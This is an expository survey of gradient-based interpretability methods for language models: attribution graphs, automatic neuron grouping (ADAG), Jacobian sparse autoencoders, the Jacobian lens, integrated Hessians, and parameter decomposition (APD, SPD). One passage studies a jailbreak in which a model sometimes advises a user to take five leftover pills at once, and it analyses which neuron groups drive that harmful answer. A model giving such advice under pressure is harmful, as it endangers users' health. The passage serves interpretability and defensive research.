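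In the original model, the slope between two features depends on all the nonlinear operations between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a version of the model in which features affect each other linearly:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onward. The features then replace the MLP blocks.
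2. Run the original model on the prompt, store its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and treat them as constants.
3. At each MLP block, add the difference between the real output and the predicted one as a fixed error term.
4. For each active feature t, run a backward pass from its input (the number that enters its activation function), blocking the gradient at the output of every MLP block.
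5. Score the edge from each earlier feature s, where a_s is the activation of s:

A(s→t) = a_s · ∂(input of t)/∂a_s

This is gradient times input, with a feature in place of the logit difference. Everything between the two features is now linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input. For example, a feature with incoming edges of 3, 2.5 and −1 has an input of 4.5. An effect that passes through other features appears as a path of several edges.

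The adjusted model produces exactly the same logits as the original because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is not evidence for the graph. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports a similar match for whole models, whose Jacobians reproduce the output almost exactly when the nonlinear factors are held constant. Such a match holds for one input and does not show how changing a feature would affect the output.

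Running the transcoder without the error terms, and with attention working normally, gives a better idea of how much the features capture. For the 18-layer model, the top next-token prediction of the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so very easy predictions did not inflate this figure.

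The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain. Ameisen and colleagues group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes" to make the graph readable.

### Testing the edges

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by multiplying a supernode's activations by −1 in the original model and comparing the effects with the graphs' edges. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital" and "Analytics" lead to features for "say DA_", and suppressing either group weakened the "say DA_" features. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph has one path from his name to "basketball" and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the features at the start of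 either path strongly affected the answer but had a smaller effect on the other path.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size was still right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning, using 6 + 6, predicts 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into these numbers.

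These results support the main paths. But the interventions also held the attention weights constant, so they could not detect errors caused by leaving attention out of the graph. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends. The error terms can affect the output, but they have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show how the model produced them.

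Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers at several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on hidden rules, however, the method did not consistently improve an auditor's predictions.

Part of each edge can be computed once for all prompts, because the direct route through the residual stream has a fixed weight, equal to the dot product of what one feature writes with what the other reads. But with millions of features, many pairs that are never active together have large weights by chance. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together, which makes more of the top connections interpretable. The ranking then depends heavily on which features occur together, so it no longer measures only how one feature acts on another.

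### Grouping and labelling the nodes automatically

Two features play the same role if the same things activate them and they have the same effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measure both with gradients, so that a program can do the grouping. They use single MLP neurons as nodes and the modified backward pass of RelP. Each neuron gets two lists of scores for each prompt:

- an input attribution, which scores each token of the prompt by gradient times input, with the neuron's activation as the output,
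- an output contribution, which is the neuron's activation times the gradient of each likely next token's logit.

Researchers usually label a neuron from the tokens where it is most active and the tokens it directly promotes. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the eight tokens before a neuron fired explained its activation well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was on an earlier token more than half the time. The gradients include these long-range effects.

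For each pair of neurons, the program computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions and that of their output contributions. It sets negative similarities to zero, then takes the harmonic mean of the two. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2·0.9·0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore go into different groups. One language model then writes a label for each group, and another predicts the group's scores from the label.

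On groups that people had already chosen for the Dallas question, predictions from automatic labels had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input attributions, compared with 0.78 for predictions from a human expert's labels. For output contributions, the correlations were 0.81 for the automatic labels and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the automatic labels because the program kept the best of 20 attempts for each group and, for output contributions, the same model wrote the labels and made the predictions.

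The automatic groups reproduced the known circuit for this question. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful answers. A hurried user complains about "ridiculous advice" and asks about five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all at once. The researchers traced 150 variants of this prompt, formed 20 groups of neurons, and changed one group at a time on the original prompt. Without any change, 28% of answers were harmful. The table also shows how each group's attribution correlated with the rate of harmful answers across the variants:

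| Automatic label | Harmful answers when set to zero | When doubled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | −0.70 |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% | +0.71 |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | −0.41 |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | −0.57 |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | +0.24 |

For the first two groups, the interventions agree with the correlations and are good evidence that these neurons influence whether the jailbreak works. The other three results fit the labels less well. The "medication safety deflection" group sounds like a safeguard and has a negative correlation, yet removing it eliminated the harmful answers. Arora and colleagues suspect that the "urgent medication reminders" group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. A label based on gradients can describe when neurons are active and which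 words they favour, but still mislead readers about what happens when those neurons are removed.

### Training features to have a sparse Jacobian

Researchers can prune a dense graph, or they can train features that have few connections in the first place. Sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active, but each active feature may still affect many others. Suppose that an MLP block turns two input features into the output

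y = x1·(1, 1) + x2·(1, −1)

If the output features are the two coordinates, the Jacobian has four non-zero entries, because each input affects both features. It has only two if the features are the coefficients of the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each input then affects only one. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but the second makes the block's computation easier to follow.

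*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to find such features by training two autoencoders together, one on the input of an MLP block and one on its output. The training loss penalises reconstruction errors and large entries in the Jacobian from the input features to the output features.

Computing every entry of the Jacobian during training would be impractical, since 20,000 features on each side give 400 million entries. But each autoencoder keeps only its k largest coefficients at a token, so at most k² entries can be non-zero, or 1,024 when k = 32.

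The penalty applies to local slopes, so saturation can hide a strong connection. A sparse Jacobian therefore suggests a simple computation, but interventions are needed to confirm it.

### The J-space

The same connection between two features can vary a great deal from one prompt to the next. An average over many prompts shows what a direction in the residual stream tends to do. This is the basis of the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged the Jacobian from the residual stream at that layer to the final one:

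J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position t and every position t′ from t onward, so it includes effects on words that the model may output much later. Building the matrix takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the final residual stream. For a model as wide as GPT-2 XL, that would be 1.6 million backward passes, but they cover every layer and need to be run only once.

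To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h))

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The result is a ranking of tokens. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so it assumes that directions have the same meaning in every layer.

Suppose one direction raises the logit for "Texas" by 0.5 on every prompt, and the logit for "Austin" by 3 on one prompt in a hundred. The average effects are 0.5 and 0.03, so the lens translates the direction as "Texas". On the one prompt where the direction raises the logit for "Austin", the ordinary Jacobian would translate it as "Austin". The average therefore describes a direction's general effect but can hide its role in a particular answer.

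Each token has its own lens vector, a row of W_U·J_ℓ. The J-space is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of activation variance.

To test whether this small part affects the model's answers, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They swapped the "Soccer" component of the activations with the "Rugby" component, and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test with fourteen categories, swapping lens vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

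They also built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping the inside part worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also prevented the model from rebuilding the concept inside the J-space in later layers, the outside part's success rate fell to zero.

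The method chooses the lens vectors for their average effect on output tokens, which makes this result less surprising. We would expect a change along them to affect the output more than an equally large change in another direction. Tests on concepts that the model does not output are more informative. The researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". According to Anthropic, Claude could still converse normally and recall simple facts with the J-space suppressed, but it lost what the company calls "higher-order cognitive functions".

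The J-space is defined entirely by Jacobians, but the findings don't depend entirely on them. The researchers report that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Second derivatives and interactions

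A Jacobian contains only first derivatives, so it cannot show how the effect of one component depends on another. The simplest example is

y = x1·x2

at the input (1, 1). The gradient is (1, 1), so gradient times input gives 1 + 1 = 2, although the output is 1. Each score is correct for its own input, because setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1. But adding them counts the same loss twice.

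The second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, with entry ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ in row i and column j. Here it is

[0 1]
[1 0]

For a change Δ in the inputs, the second-order Taylor expansion is

change in y = Σᵢ gᵢ·Δᵢ + ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·Δᵢ·Δⱼ

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. Setting both inputs to zero means Δ = (−1, −1). The first sum is −2 and the second is ½·(1 + 1) = 1, so y falls by 1, which is correct. Counted as a contribution to the output, the mixed second derivative supplies the missing −1.

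With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients scores each input 1/2. The gradient a fraction α of the way along the path is (α, α), which averages to (1/2, 1/2) over the path. The scores now add up to the output, but they don't show that the two inputs work only together, because a sum such as 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has the same scores at this point.

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, keep this information by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application gives a score for input i, which is itself a function of all the inputs. The second divides that score among the inputs j. For two different inputs, the result is

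Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

where x′ is the baseline. The scores Γᵢⱼ for one i add up to its integrated gradients score, and all of them together add up to the change in output.

For the product, the first application gives x1·x2/2 for each input. Dividing each of these again gives 1/4 for each of Γ₁₁, Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁ and Γ₂₂, so the interaction between x1 and x2 gets 1/2 in total. For the sum 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, the interaction gets 0, so the method distinguishes the two functions. But the product also gets 1/4 for each input on its own, although neither has any effect while the other is zero. These scores, like those from integrated gradients, depend on a convention for dividing shared effects.

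ReLU networks cause a further difficulty because second derivatives can miss their interactions. The function relu(x1 + x2 − 1) also needs both inputs to reach its value of 1 at (1, 1), but it consists of two linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kink. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus before they compute the scores. Many language models use smoother activation functions that don't need this replacement.

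The main limitation is the number of pairs. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion at a single token position. We can compute the Hessian H one column at a time without building the whole matrix. We take the dot product of the gradient with a vector v and differentiate the result, which gives Hv for a small multiple of the work of a backward pass. In the example, the gradient is (x2, x1), so v = (1, 0) picks out x2, whose gradient (0, 1) is the first column of H. For 1,000 tokens and 50 points on the path, computing all the columns takes 50,000 such products. Doing this for every neuron would take millions, and the resulting table would be too large to read.

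We don't need the separate pairs to correct the scores of individual components. Let D = x − x′ be the change from the baseline. The corrected score for component i is

gᵢ·Dᵢ − ½·Dᵢ·(HD)ᵢ

which takes a single product, HD, for all components together. In the example, HD is (1, 1) and each score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods agree exactly whenever the function is quadratic. The individual pairs matter only if we want to know which components interact, and then it makes sense to look for them among a few dozen components that a cheaper method has already selected.

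### Splitting up the weights with gradients

Another approach is to divide the network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) to do this. APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and trains a set of vectors, called parameter components, to add up to it. Training also aims for each input to need only a few components and for each component to be as simple as possible. One component might store a single fact, even if that fact involves neurons in several layers.

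For the second aim, APD has to identify which components the network uses on a given input. Testing every combination of deletions would take too many forward passes, so APD uses gradients instead. It estimates a component's effect on one output number, to first order, as the dot product of the component with the gradient of that number with respect to the weights. This is gradient times input applied to weights. APD keeps the k components with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others.

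As *Backward Lens* showed, the weight gradient of a layer at one token is the outer product of its input x and its error vector δ. Suppose that a component reads along a direction r and writes along a direction w. Its score is then

(x·r) · (δ·w)

so it scores highly only if the direction it reads is present in the input and the direction it writes matters to the output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on tiny networks for which they knew or could guess the right answer. One network stored 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. Deleting half the components, but none that the input needed, usually changed the output little. However, some components also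 partly computed a second function.

### The argument over accuracy

Online commenters disagreed about whether gradients are accurate enough for this purpose. One sceptic asked whether anyone had compared the scores with the effects of switching components off. Someone from the project replied that they had done so in earlier versions, mostly on one hand-built network, and had noticed little difference. They expected plain gradients to be insufficient for larger models and planned to try integrated gradients or a learned mask. Another commenter said that in their experience gradient scores, especially integrated gradients, were almost identical to deletion effects, and that interpreting the scores was harder. The sceptic mainly worried that a saturated softmax could make the method miss the things a network has learned to do most reliably.

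Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found evidence for both sides. In GPT-2 Small, plain gradient scores closely matched the effects of patching for attention outputs but matched them poorly for MLP outputs. Good agreement on one kind of component is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on another, and neither result concerns parameter components.

### Random masks instead of gradient scores

The project's researchers soon gave up the gradient scores. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) argue that such scores are often poor estimates of causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. The second claim, for which they cite Adebayo and colleagues, needs some qualification because plain gradients passed those tests and gradient times input had mixed results. They also replaced APD because each component took up as much memory as the entire network,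 and because the method worked only if they chose k well, although they would not normally know how many components an input needs.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into many rank-1 matrices, which take much less memory. For each one, a very small network predicts its causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Each training step then works as follows:

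1. Predict g for every rank-1 matrix on the current input.
2. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each, and multiply the matrix by g + (1 − g)·r.
3. Run the network with these altered weights and compare its output with the original output.
4. Update the matrices and the predictions to reduce the difference, with a penalty on large values of g and another for matrices that don't add up to the original weights.

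The matrix stays intact if g is 1, but if g is 0, the network has to give the right output however much of the matrix remains. The method therefore defines a part as unimportant if we can remove any amount of it, in any combination with other unimportant parts, without changing the result.

This definition handles saturation. Suppose that two parts each supply a signal of 1, and that

y = 1 − relu(1 − A − B)

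The gradient is zero for both parts because either one is enough. If SPD gives both an importance of 0, it multiplies each by a random number between 0 and 1. Half the time, the two numbers add up to less than 1 and the output falls. Training therefore raises the importances until they add up to at least 1. As with learned masks, this alone does not determine whether one part gets all the importance or the two share it.

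SPD still trains with gradients, which pass through the random masks to update the predictions of g. But the predictions now have to work when the network actually runs with parts of its weights missing, and further training can correct them if they don't.

On the network with 40 features, SPD's components had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the correct ones and were within about 1% of the correct length. SPD also succeeded on a version with an extra layer, where APD failed, and on a network that spread its computations over three layers. In the network that computes 100 functions, APD split the final weight matrix into about 100 parts, while SPD treated it as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues consider SPD's result more accurate and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k.

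These results show that SPD is the better method, but not how much of APD's problems came from its gradients. SPD also removed k and restricted the components to rank 1, and either change could explain much of the improvement. SPD still requires adjusting the strength of the penalty on g, since too strong or too weak a penalty produced the wrong components. Someone also has to group the rank-1 matrices into larger mechanisms, which was easy only because the researchers already knew the answer for these small networks. The group has since moved on to language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, decomposes the 28 million weights outside the embeddings in a model with about 67 million.
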